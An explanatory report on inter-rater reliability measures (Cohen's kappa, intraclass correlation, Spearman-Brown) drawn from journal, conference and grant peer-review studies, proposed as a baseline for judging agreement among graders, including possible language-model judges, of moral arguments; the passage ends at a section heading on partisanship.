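# Agreement among academic peer reviewers as a baseline for grading moral arguments

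## Measuring agreement between two judges of the same text

A researcher who wants to know how good a set of moral arguments is, whether people or language models wrote them, needs someone to score them. Trained philosophers are the natural choice, preferably more than one. Suppose two philosophers independently score the quality of the same hundred short arguments, on questions such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient. Their scores will differ. The researcher then has to decide whether the scores are usable, and perhaps also whether a language model can serve as a judge in place of one of the philosophers. To decide either, the researcher needs to know how closely the graders agree and how much agreement one can reasonably expect from experts doing this kind of work.

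Inter-rater reliability is the statistical term for the degree to which independent raters give the same items the same scores, or at least rank them in the same order. Academic peer review is an obvious place to look for a comparison. Reviewers for journals and funding bodies are experts who read texts that argue for a conclusion, and they must combine several kinds of merit into one verdict. Journal editors also routinely send the same manuscript to two or more reviewers, which produces the data needed to study agreement. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, found 84 studies of the reliability of journal reviews published between 1966 and 2008. Research continues on a larger scale. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, drew on 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders.

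### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict. In a hypothetical set of 200 manuscripts, each goes to two reviewers who may only accept or reject. Both reviewers reject 105 manuscripts, both accept 25, and they split on the other 70. They agree on 130 of 200, or 65%.

Most of that agreement would arise by chance. If the 70 splits fall evenly in both directions, each reviewer accepts 60 manuscripts (30%) and rejects 140 (70%). Two people who independently chose verdicts at random at those rates would both reject 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the manuscripts and both accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%.

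| Verdicts on 200 manuscripts | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both reject | 105 | 98 |
| Both accept | 25 | 18 |
| Split | 70 | 84 |

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures agreement beyond the chance level:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

Here P is the observed proportion of agreement and E is the proportion expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. For the 200 manuscripts, kappa is (0.65 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.07 / 0.42, or 0.17. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

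Kappa is the proportion by which reviewers' disagreements fall below the number expected by chance. In the example of 200 manuscripts, chance would produce 84 disagreements, and the reviewers have 70. The difference of 14 is a sixth of 84, which gives a kappa of about 0.17, but it is only 7% of the 200 manuscripts. Bornmann and colleagues, who also found an average kappa of 0.17 across studies of journal reviews, therefore overstate the agreement when they interpret this figure as agreement on 17% more of the manuscripts than chance would predict.

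The chance level is high in real data too. A blog post, *reproducible peer review*, works through the figures from a study of two neuroscience journals by Peter Rothwell and Christopher Martyn. One journal had 179 pairs of reviews, and 61% of the 358 votes favoured acceptance, with or without revision. Random votes at that rate would give about 67 pairs in which both reviewers accept and 27 in which both reject, so more than half of the pairs would agree by chance. Because the chance level depends on how often raters accept, kappas from journals with different acceptance rates are not strictly comparable without some correction.

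Kappa suits verdicts that fall into categories, such as accept or reject. Verdicts on a rubric criterion are also categorical, because a criterion is a single stated requirement, such as "answers the most serious objection", that an argument either meets or does not meet. If two philosophers judge the same hundred arguments against one criterion, their verdicts form a table of the same form as the one above, and the researcher can compute kappa in the same way.

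Many papers describe kappa with a word from a scale that two statisticians, J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch, set out in 1977. On their scale a kappa below 0 is "poor", up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". The reviewers of the 200 manuscripts reach slight agreement. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for the one example in their paper, but researchers have long treated them as a finding. Löwe (2022), in *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers*, quotes their disclaimer and adds that no such labels could carry over from one use to another. Agreement that is substantial enough for checking paperclips in a factory may be far too low for a test for a deadly contagious disease.

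For moral arguments too, how much agreement is enough depends on how the scores will be used. A researcher comparing the average quality of two large collections can tolerate a good deal of noise in each score, since much of it cancels out over hundreds of arguments. A teacher who has to pass or fail a student on one essay needs a more reliable score. A kappa of 0.5 is called "moderate" in both cases, but neither person can use that label to decide whether the agreement is high enough.

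### The intraclass correlation

Graders often use a scale, say from 1 to 7, and kappa in its plain form handles scales badly. It counts a 5 against a 6 as a disagreement, and a 1 against a 7 as a disagreement of the same size. Weighted kappa repairs this by giving partial credit for near misses. The more common tool for scales is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the items:

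ICC = variance from items / (variance from items + variance from raters)

The second term in the denominator covers whatever makes two people give different scores to the same text. One of them may be harsher in general, dislike a particular style of argument, or have been tired when reading this text.

If the manuscripts contribute a variance of 1 and the reviewers a variance of 2, the ICC is 1 / (1 + 2), or one third, which is close to the average of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues report for single journal reviewers. This means that one third of the variance in scores comes from differences between manuscripts and two thirds from differences between reviewers. It does not mean that the reviewers agree about a third of the manuscripts.

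Having two reviewers read the same manuscript, rather than two different ones picked at random, narrows the typical gap between their scores by less than a fifth. When they read the same manuscript, the difference between their scores has a variance of 2 + 2 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2 points. When they read different manuscripts, the variance is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the standard deviation is about 2.4 points. Agreement on rankings is also weak. If scores follow a bell curve and two reviewers each read the same pair of manuscripts, they will put the pair in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

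A researcher sees only scores, never the two variances, and so has to estimate them. With k raters for each item, the usual estimate is

ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1) × W)

where W is the average variance of the scores within an item, and B is k times the variance of the items' mean scores. In the example, with two reviewers, W is 2. The mean of two reviews has a variance of 1 + 2/2 = 2 across manuscripts, so that B is 4, and the formula gives (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), one third again.

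There is more than one ICC, and the choice matters when one grader is consistently more severe. Suppose two philosophers give a hundred arguments the same scores, except that one always gives a point less. If each philosopher's scores have a variance of 1, the formula above gives an ICC of only about 0.6, because it counts the constant gap as disagreement. A correlation coefficient, or a version of the ICC that measures only consistency, would be a perfect 1. The consistency figure is enough for someone who only needs to know which arguments are better, but not for someone who has set a pass mark, since the severe philosopher will fail some arguments that the other passes. A model judge that always scored a point too high would raise the same problem, but it could easily be fixed by subtracting a point from each score.

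### One rater and a panel

All the figures so far describe single-rater reliability, the reliability of one person's score taken alone. Journals and funders seldom act on one score. They average several, and the average is more reliable than its parts, because the reviewers' idiosyncrasies partly cancel while the merits of the manuscript stay the same. With k independent reviewers, the reviewers' variance in the average falls to 2/k in the running example. Two reviewers give a panel reliability of 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. With six it is 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75. The general rule, known as the Spearman-Brown formula, is

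panel reliability = k × R / (1 + (k − 1) × R)

where R is the single-rater reliability.

A single review is much less reliable than the average of several, so confusing the two figures can mislead. Using the same reviews from the four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg and colleagues put the reliability of a single review between 0.18 and 0.29, and that of the average score, over the three to five reviews an application typically received, between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which many researchers treat as the threshold for good reliability, the funders would have needed between 8 and 14 reviewers for each application. A reported reliability of 0.6 may therefore describe individual reviewers who are fairly consistent or the average of several who are quite inconsistent. A researcher who uses such a figure as a standard for one philosopher, or for one model judge, first has to find out how many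 reviews were averaged to produce it.

Raters' errors cancel out only if they are independent. Panels that talk before they score tend to agree more, but Hesselberg and colleagues warn that this does not necessarily make their scores more reliable. Deference to a senior member, or to whoever spoke first, will bring the scores closer together without adding information about the application. Two philosophers who discussed each argument before scoring it would have the same problem. Their kappa would go up, and the researcher would lose the only evidence of how far they differed beforehand.

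### Reliability and validity

Reliability concerns whether raters agree, and validity concerns whether their scores track the quality they are supposed to measure. Hesselberg and colleagues compare reviewing to taking a patient's temperature twice in quick succession. The thermometer is still useful if the readings differ by 0.3 °C but not if they differ by 3 °C, whatever the cause. A thermometer that gave the same reading every time but was two degrees too high would be perfectly reliable, yet useless to anyone who did not know about the error.

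Low reliability limits validity, though high reliability does not guarantee it. In classical test theory, scores cannot correlate with any outside standard of quality more strongly than the square root of their reliability, so a single score with an ICC of one third can correlate with such a standard at no more than about 0.58.

In Löwe's toy model of mathematical refereeing, one in five submissions contains a fatal error. A referee who spots the error rejects the paper, and otherwise accepts or rejects it on taste, with even odds. If each referee catches only one fatal error in ten but they share exactly the same tastes, their kappa is 0.96, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. Yet their decisions depend very little on whether the mathematics is right, since each referee accepts 45% of the papers with fatal errors and 50% of the sound ones.

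In the opposite case, the model's referees catch every fatal error but have tastes independent of one another, and kappa falls to 0.17, the value for the 200 manuscripts above. An editor who chose referees by kappa alone would reject them in favor of the higher-scoring referees who miss nine fatal errors in ten.

Löwe stresses that the model applies beyond mathematics. It fits any verdict that combines a search for faults with a subjective judgement of merit, and the grading of a moral argument seems to be one. A grader checks whether the conclusion follows and whether a key term changes meaning partway through, and also judges how illuminating the argument is. Two philosophers trained in the same department may well agree on how illuminating it is and both overlook the same equivocation. A model judge trained on their scores could then agree with both and overlook it too.

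## Choosing a baseline figure from the sciences

The obvious first candidates for a baseline are the averages that Bornmann and colleagues found for journal reviewers, a kappa of 0.17 and an ICC of 0.34. Both come from a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Some studies reported on more than one journal or period, so there were 70 reliability coefficients in total. Twenty-six were kappas, and their mean has a 95% confidence interval of 0.13 to 0.21. The other 44 were ICCs or ordinary correlations, and their mean has a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 0.40.

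The average of 0.34 depends heavily on how one weights the studies, even though the interval around it looks narrow. Weighting each study strictly by its precision, which mostly means by its size, gives 0.23. This fixed-effects model assumes that reviewers everywhere have the same true reliability and that studies differ only by chance, but the studies differed far more than chance would explain. The figure of 0.34 comes from a random-effects model, which allows reliability to vary from journal to journal and gives small studies more weight. It is higher because the small studies found more agreement than the large ones.

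Bornmann and colleagues tested seven features of the studies to find out why their results differed. They detected no difference by discipline, decade, type of coefficient, use of full papers or abstracts, or whether authors' names were hidden from reviewers. Studies of more manuscripts reported lower agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, but the regression coefficients in their table imply a steeper fall, to about 0.30. Studies that described the reviewers' rating scale also reported lower agreement. Together, the number of manuscripts and the description of the scale account for about 87% of the variation between studies.

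Bornmann and colleagues infer that small studies get published only if they find high agreement. They also treat a missing description of the scale as a sign of poor work, and conclude that high figures are less credible than low ones. The evidence about the scale is weak, because only 4 of the 44 coefficients came from studies without a description. The argument about size is stronger, though small studies may find higher agreement for other reasons, for instance because they cover specialised journals whose few reviewers share a background. On either explanation, 0.34 is too high for a large journal with many reviewers. The final regression model predicts a reliability of about 0.17 for a study of 1,000 manuscripts that describes a scale with a handful of categories.

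A large study from the same year found about the same level of agreement. Kravitz, Franks and colleagues (2010), in *Editorial Peer Reviewers’ Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, examined all 2,264 manuscripts that the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* sent out for review between 2004 and 2008. The reviewers' kappa on whether to reject a manuscript or consider it further was 0.11. The ICC computed from the same recommendations was 0.17 for manuscripts and 0.23 for reviewers, where the ICC for reviewers measures how far one person's recommendations resemble each other across different manuscripts. Knowing who the reviewer was would therefore have helped an editor predict a recommendation more than knowing which manuscript it was about. Kravitz and colleagues calculated that the journal would need 18 reviewers per manuscript to reach a panel reliability of 0.8.

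The editors still relied on the recommendations. They rejected 88% of the manuscripts that every reviewer wanted to reject and 20% of those that no reviewer wanted to reject. They had already turned away nearly two thirds of all submissions before any reviewer saw them, probably including the papers on which reviewers would most easily have agreed.

### When two committees judge the same papers

An author cares less about how well two reviewers agree than about whether other reviewers would have made the same decision. The direct test is to make each decision twice, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, has run two such experiments. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the first, which they ran as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. They split the reviewers at random into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions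 to both. The committees decided independently, and 166 papers completed the process.

| NeurIPS 2014 | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9% by the report's counts, though its text prints 25.0%. Two committees that accepted papers at random at the same rates would disagree on about 39%, so kappa is 0.33. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, which was the result that caused a stir at the time.

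NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and got nearly the same result. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer et al., 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again. Chance would have produced disagreement on 35%, which gives a kappa of 0.34. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) points out that the total includes 118 withdrawn papers, on which the committees could not disagree. Without them, the rate of disagreement is 26.6% and kappa is 0.31.

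These kappas are about twice the average of 0.17 for journal reviewers, but they are the wrong baseline for one philosopher working alone because they measure agreement between committees. Each committee's decision drew on three or four reviews, some discussion, and the judgement of an area chair, the senior researcher who oversees the reviews for a group of papers.

The experiments do allow an estimate of a single reviewer's reliability, and it is lower than the one Cortes and Lawrence give. Their model divides each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a constant for the individual reviewer's severity, and a remainder that reflects that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. With severity removed, the shared part makes up half of the variance, which gives a single-rater reliability of 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence regard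 this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' scores, but those scores are averages over at least three reviewers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a single-rater reliability of 0.50 would produce a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three. A correlation of 0.55 between such averages implies a single-rater reliability of only 0.29. The 2021 experiment gives a similar estimate. The correlation between its committees was 0.586, from which Huang derives a single-rater reliability of 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers and 0.32 if it had three.

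The lower estimate also explains a discrepancy in the 2014 results. Cortes and Lawrence ran a simulation that assumed a reliability of 0.50. It predicted that one committee would accept about 63% of the papers that the other accepted, but the real figure was about half. Cortes and Lawrence attribute the gap to the small number of accepted papers and the simplicity of the simulation, but lower reviewer reliability would produce it too.

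Reviewers on the same committee probably agree more than reviewers on different committees partly because they can read each other's reviews before settling on a final score. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, by comparing the scores reviewers gave in 2024 and 2025 before authors replied with their final scores. The average gap between two reviewers of the same paper shrank by 9 to 10%. This is probably too small to explain the whole difference between 0.50 and 0.29, but it means that scores collected after discussion overstate how well independent readers agree.

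The same caution applies to the largest recent estimate. Huang, an independent researcher, analysed the final scores of about 36,000 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Differences between papers accounted for 43% of the variance in scores in 2025, or 37% when he excluded withdrawn papers. He used the scores to simulate decisions by two committees of four, and estimated that they would disagree on 24% of papers in 2025. When he tested the method against the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, it predicted disagreement on 21.9% of papers, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%. The simulated committees agreed too often, as one would expect if discussion had already pulled the scores together. Huang found no reliable sign that decisions had become more or less arbitrary over the nine years.

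For its 2026 conference, ICLR adopted a six-level scale, from 0 to 10 in steps of two. Among 112,001 pairs of reviewers, *DeepInstructor* (2026) found that 34% gave the same score, 46% were one level apart and 20% were further apart. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) calculates that, if the conference simply accepted the papers with the highest average scores, moving one randomly chosen reviewer's score by one level would reverse the decision on about 30% of submissions. These agreement rates cannot serve as a baseline, because most scores cluster around the acceptance threshold, and so two reviewers of entirely different papers would also often be within one level of each other.

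### Whether narrower questions help

A researcher who finds these figures discouraging might ask reviewers about originality, rigour and importance separately instead of asking for an overall verdict. If reviewers disagree overall only because they weigh these qualities differently, they should agree more on each quality.

Journals and funders have tried this for decades. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (Lee, 2012) collects single-rater reliabilities for separate criteria. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?* (Thelwall and Hołyst, 2023) gives a longer list and adds a new study. The table gives a selection, with the reliability of the overall verdict where one exists.

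| Where | Soundness | Importance | Originality | Overall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Research Council | 0.15 (methodology), 0.16 (merit) | – | 0.17 | 0.19–0.21 | Lee |
| *Educational Psychology* | 0.23 | 0.12 | – | – | Lee |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 0.19 | 0.28 | – | 0.26 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* | 0.27 | 0.33 (including originality) | – | 0.24 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
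| *Developmental Review* | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.44 | Thelwall and Hołyst |
| *SciPost Physics* | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.45 (sum of the three) | Thelwall and Hołyst |

Reviewers do not consistently agree more when they rate each criterion separately. At the Australian Research Council, which funds research across the disciplines, reviewers agreed slightly less about originality or methodology than about the proposal as a whole. At *Developmental Review*, they agreed much less about separate criteria than about the submission as a whole. Differences in how reviewers weigh the criteria therefore cannot be the main cause of disagreement, since reviewers still disagree when they rate a single criterion.

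The *SciPost Physics* study is the most informative of these because Thelwall and Hołyst chose a case in which agreement ought to be easy. They took 505 theoretical papers from a journal that publishes its reviewers' scores. Theoretical physics is a mature field, and a competent reviewer can usually follow a whole paper, whereas a paper in cell biology may combine several specialists' work. Agreement was at the high end of the range, but the difference between agreement about validity (0.40) and about originality (0.36) was well within the margin of error, even though one might expect experts to agree more about what is correct than about what is interesting.

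Thelwall and Hołyst also report that 86% of the scores were equal or one point apart on a six-point scale. This makes agreement look much better than an ICC of 0.4 does, but a good deal of the closeness would arise whichever papers the reviewers had read, because just under half of all scores on each criterion were the second highest available. The ICC of 0.45 for the sum of the three scores is more useful to a researcher. It is higher than the ICC for any single score because adding criteria together cancels some of the noise in each, much as averaging several reviewers does. Separate criteria can therefore be useful even when agreement on each is poor, provided the researcher combines the scores.

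Much higher figures exist for checklists. Thelwall and Hołyst describe a 1991 study in which nine judges assessed 36 review articles in the health sciences. The judges' ICC was 0.87 on whether an article reported its search methods, 0.68 on whether it avoided bias in selecting studies, 0.52 on whether it combined the findings appropriately, and 0.40 on whether the data supported the conclusions. All four questions are narrow, but agreement was lower on those that depended more on judging the text than on finding something in it. On the last question, which is the closest to assessing an argument, the judges agreed no more than the physicists did.

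That study's design probably helped as well. The same nine people read every article, so they could form a common standard, whereas a journal sends each manuscript to different reviewers who see it in isolation. When ordinary reviewers for *Social Work Research* answered similarly narrow questions, the ICC was 0.13 for whether a manuscript described its methods in detail, 0.18 for whether the data supported the conclusions and about zero for whether the statistics were correct. Each figure comes from no more than 54 manuscripts, but they suggest that narrow questions do little to improve agreement unless the raters also share an understanding of what counts as a yes.

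Graders of moral arguments can apply the rubric criterion "mentions an objection" by checking the text, but to apply "answers the most serious objection" they must first decide which objection is the most serious. They will probably agree more on the first criterion, but it captures much less of what makes an argument good. A researcher could raise reliability by filling the rubric with criteria like the first, but the scores would then measure thoroughness.

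### Matching the figure to the use

When individual graders each give a pass or fail verdict, the closest comparison is the average kappa of 0.17 for journal reviewers, though the figure for one large journal, the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*, was only 0.11. When panels of three or four graders each reach a joint verdict, the NeurIPS experiments are a better match, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.34. Both comparisons assume that the graders pass a broadly similar share of the arguments.

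The usual figure for a score on a scale is the ICC of 0.34, but most of the better evidence gives lower values. The size-weighted average in the meta-analysis is 0.23, the Norwegian grant reviews gave 0.18 to 0.29, and the correlations between NeurIPS committees imply 0.26 to 0.32. About 0.3 is a reasonable summary for a single grader, and *SciPost Physics* shows that it can reach about 0.4 under some conditions.

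However, a low baseline is easy to beat, so anyone who wants to show that their graders or model judge perform well has a motive to choose one. Other comparisons are also available. Lee cites a textbook of psychological testing that puts single-rater reliability at about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test. Philosophers who score short moral arguments against a common rubric are in some ways more like essay markers than like journal reviewers, who get long, technical manuscripts one at a time. Graders with a reliability of 0.35 would match the peer reviewers but fall well short of the essay markers.

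Ranking the best work is harder than either of these tasks. In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (revised January 2026), Boudreau reviewed 52 published experiments conducted inside working journals, conferences and funding agencies. He concludes that peer review is more dependable at screening out unacceptable submissions than at ranking good ones. He argues that this is because reviewers have to judge new work by existing knowledge, which gives them the least guidance about the most original submissions. The conclusion is his interpretation of varied experiments, which he read closely but did not pool into a single estimate. None of the experiments could directly measure a submission's true quality.

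The NeurIPS committees agreed about equally well on rejections and acceptances once chance is taken into account, so their table does not prove the same point. Each committee rejected about 82% of the papers the other rejected and accepted only half of those the other accepted. But two committees that rejected 74% of papers at random would repeat 74% of each other's rejections and 26% of each other's acceptances. In both cases, the real committees covered about a third of the distance from those chance figures to perfect agreement.

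Later citations provide better evidence. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations, with a correlation of 0.05. Among the rejected papers they could trace to another outlet, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a rough measure of quality, and the accepted papers had a narrower spread of scores, which would weaken any correlation. With those reservations, the pattern fits Boudreau's conclusion.

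Top rankings also change when the same reviewers rescore the same papers. Kargaran and colleagues found that, at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, over 40% of the papers in the top 5% by average score dropped out of that group after reviewers saw the authors' replies and revised their scores. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% dropped out of theirs.

Some of this instability would occur even if reviewers judged excellent work as well as any other work. Suppose two committees' average scores follow a bell curve and have the 2021 correlation of 0.586. About half of the papers in one committee's top 23% will be in the other's top 23%, which is what happened. Only about 30% of the papers in one committee's top 5% will be in the other's top 5%. Papers near a high cut-off differ little in quality, so a little noise is enough to reorder them.

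The overlap is even smaller with single graders. If two philosophers score a hundred moral arguments with a single-rater reliability of 0.3, and each picks the best ten, their lists will share about two arguments on average, compared with one if they picked at random. The same is true of the worst ten, assuming scores follow a bell curve. The philosophers would agree more about the worst arguments only if some had faults too obvious for either to miss.

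## Checking the figure against philosophy and the humanities

None of the agreement figures so far comes from a philosophy journal. Philosophers might agree less than scientists, because experiments can rarely settle their disputes. They might agree more, because a philosophy paper, like one in theoretical physics, usually lays out its whole argument for the referee to check. A researcher who takes about 0.3 as the baseline for a single philosopher's scores assumes that differences between fields are small or cancel out.

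A reliability coefficient from a philosophy journal would test that assumption, but nobody seems to have published one. Searches of journals' policies, editors' reports and the profession's main news site turn up no kappa or ICC for any philosophy journal's referees. The closest measurements are of agreement among reviewers of humanities grant proposals.

### What philosophy journals have published

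*Ergo*, an online journal that covers all areas of philosophy, has come closest to measuring agreement among its referees. Jonathan Weisberg, one of its managing editors at the time, analysed its records in a series of blog posts. Daily Nous' *Does Referee Gender Make a Difference?* (2017), an article on a news site for academic philosophers, summarises one of them. Women who refereed for the journal recommended rejection or major revision somewhat more often than men did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.31 in Weisberg's original test and 0.09 when he grouped the verdicts this way). This analysis compares the average severity of two groups, which could be equal even if the referees disagreed about every paper.

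A reader of that article asked what happens when referees disagree, and whether the most negative recommendation always wins. Weisberg replied that he had just drafted a post on the second question, mainly "for entertainment purposes". Daily Nous also lists a post called "How Bad Is Reviewer 2, Actually? Data from a Philosophy Journal". *Ergo* therefore probably has pairs of recommendations on the same papers, which are enough to compute a kappa.

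Ergo receives over 1,000 submissions a year, and according to its current policy, editors reject about two thirds of them without outside review. That leaves more than 300 papers that are sent out for review. If each had two independent reports, one year's records would be enough to estimate an ICC of 0.3 to within about 0.1.

But many papers may not have two reports. An older version of *Ergo*'s *Peer Review Policy* allowed one negative report to end the review, which could badly distort a kappa. In the earlier example of 200 manuscripts, the first reviewer rejects 140 and accepts 60. If every first rejection ended the review, only those 60 manuscripts would get a second report, and the second reviewer would accept 25 of them. Agreement would fall from 65% to 42%. Kappa would fall to zero, as it would at almost any level of real agreement, because all the remaining first verdicts would be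 acceptances. If only half of the first rejections ended the review, kappa would stay at about 0.17. Anyone analysing *Ergo*'s records would have to find out how often its editors stopped after one report.

The journal has also changed the verdicts referees can give. Daily Nous' *Ergo Eliminates "Major Revisions" Option for Editors and Referees* (2024) quotes an email in which Ben Bradley, another managing editor, explains that the journal will now reject even very promising papers if they need a lot of work. Two referees who would once have chosen "reject" and "major revisions" now both choose "reject", so they count as agreeing even though neither has changed their mind about the paper. Kappas from before and after the change would therefore not be comparable.

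Elsewhere, papers often don't have two referees to compare. The blog of the American Philosophical Association (APA) runs a survey in which authors report how journals treated their papers. The average number of reviewers is 1.5 on the APA's page for the *Journal of Philosophy* and 2.2 on its page for *Philosophy of Science*. The survey records the journal's verdict but not each referee's, so it could not measure agreement even where a paper had two referees.

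Rupert, writing in *How to Read Rejection* as one of the two editors-in-chief of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, says that the journal's editors sometimes ask for further opinions when the first reports are mixed. A paper with three reports contributes three pairs of referees, while a paper with two contributes one, so a simple count of pairs would give extra weight to the papers that caused disagreement. Rupert also mentions cases in which two referees both recommend minor revisions but tell the editors in confidence that they merely failed to find a major flaw. Their reports would count as agreement that the manuscript is nearly ready to publish, even though the editors may well reject it.

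Rupert encourages authors to give up the idea that a manuscript has a definite quality that any expert should be able to see. He proposes treating referee reports as "multiple noisy measurements", so that two enthusiastic referees are much stronger evidence of a paper's importance than one enthusiast and one critic. The Spearman-Brown formula rests on the same reasoning, although Rupert does not estimate how noisy the measurements are.

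He does report that he and his fellow editor seldom differed when they independently judged which submissions to reject without review. He gives no figure, and two people who each reject a large share of submissions will often agree by chance. Unlike two referees, the editors also worked through scores of submissions together and shared a view of what the journal should publish. Graders of moral arguments could gain the same advantages if they scored a common set of practice arguments and discussed the results before they began grading.

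### Measured agreement in the humanities

The best direct comparison between the humanities and the sciences uses grant proposals to the Australian Research Council. In *A Multilevel Cross-Classified Modelling Approach to Peer Review of Grant Proposals*, Jayasinghe, Marsh and Bond (2003) analysed the ratings that outside assessors gave to proposals in both areas.

| Australian Research Council | Social sciences and humanities | Sciences |
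|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 687 | 1,644 |
| Assessors | 1,928 | 4,295 |
| Ratings | 2,870 | 7,153 |
| Single-rater reliability | 0.21 | 0.19 |

These two reliabilities are the ends of the range that Lee gives for the council's overall ratings. The difference between them is smaller than its margin of error, which is between 0.04 and 0.05 with samples of this size. The true reliability in the social sciences and humanities could therefore be slightly lower than in the sciences or somewhat higher, but it is unlikely to be much lower.

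Austrian data are more favourable to the humanities. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012), in *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, examined 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The overall ICC was about 0.26, and reviewers of humanities proposals agreed significantly more than reviewers in every other research area except the technical sciences. Neither this study nor the meta-analysis of journal reviews, which found no difference by discipline, supports the idea that agreement declines with distance from the natural sciences.

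Neither grant study reports a separate figure for philosophy, and the figure for a broad group can be very different from the figure for a small field within it. If philosophy supplied one in twenty of the Australian proposals in its group, and its assessors agreed only as often as chance predicts, the group's reliability would fall by only about 0.01. Unlike a philosophy paper, a grant proposal also promises work that the applicant has yet to do. Its reviewers can be guided by the applicant's record, while someone who grades an anonymous argument has only the text. Two reviewers may therefore agree that a distinguished ethicist deserves funding without agreeing about any of her arguments.

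National research assessments would avoid some of these problems, because their assessors read finished work. Italy's assessment has used pairs of outside referees in an area that groups philosophy with history, education and psychology, but we found no agreement coefficient for philosophy alone. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a panel of philosophers reads and grades philosophy departments' publications. The Framework publishes the share of each department's work that received each final grade. Those shares don't show how often two philosophers initially disagreed about the same book or article.

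For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied how funding panels reach their decisions. She interviewed people, including philosophers, who had served on twelve American panels in the social sciences and humanities. Historians tended to agree on what good work looks like, while literary scholars disagreed even about whether quality is in the work or readers confer it. Panellists from other fields often found philosophy proposals obscure or remote from their own concerns, and some philosophers held that only philosophers were competent to judge them.

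That is evidence that philosophers disagree with other scholars, but philosophers could still agree closely with one another. For a researcher deciding whom to recruit, this matters because a panel of one philosopher, one historian and one literary scholar might agree less about moral arguments than three philosophers would. The mixed panel's members would look for different things.

Lamont also found that panellists followed informal rules: they deferred to whoever knew a field best and tried to judge each proposal by the standards of its own discipline. These rules help a panel reach decisions its members can accept, but they also make its final votes a poor guide to how much the members agreed independently.

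### Why rejection rates do not measure disagreement

Philosophy journals are extremely selective, which philosophers sometimes cite as a sign that refereeing has gone wrong. Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025) reproduced the *Journal of Philosophy*'s figures for the first half of 2025. The journal received 403 submissions and had accepted one by 1 July. One reader blamed a "mass collective failure of referees".

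The full figures do not support that charge. The editors rejected 192 papers without sending them to referees, rejected another 63 with comments, and asked for revisions to 9. Another 30 were withdrawn or failed a pre-assessment, and 108 were still in progress. The count of one acceptance also excludes any paper submitted in 2024 and accepted in 2025, as Daily Nous later added in a correction. Leading journals almost never accept a paper without revisions, so even one acceptance within six months is more than some readers expected. The philosopher Brian Weatherson commented that the journal had accepted about 90% of revised papers the year before, and he expected it to accept about nine of the new submissions.

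Selectivity is easier to judge from figures for a full year's submissions. Another commenter, David Wallace, noted that *Ethics*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, had accepted 10 (2%) of the 510 papers it received in 2022, with only one still undecided by April 2024.

An acceptance rate of 2% is compatible with any level of agreement between referees. Suppose a journal sends every paper to two referees and publishes those that both recommend. If the referees agree perfectly, each recommends the same 2 papers in every 100. If they choose at random, each might recommend 14 in every 100, and about 2 of those would be recommended by both by chance. The journal accepts 2% of submissions in either case, but kappa is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Readers would need to know how many papers only one referee recommended to tell the two cases apart, and philosophy journals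 do not publish that number.

Authors' reports can't replace the journals' own records. In the APA survey, authors who had submitted to the *Journal of Philosophy* reported an acceptance rate of 21.55%. That is roughly ten times the rate Weatherson's estimate implies, probably because authors whose papers were accepted are more willing to fill in a survey.

### Partisanship and complaints about referees

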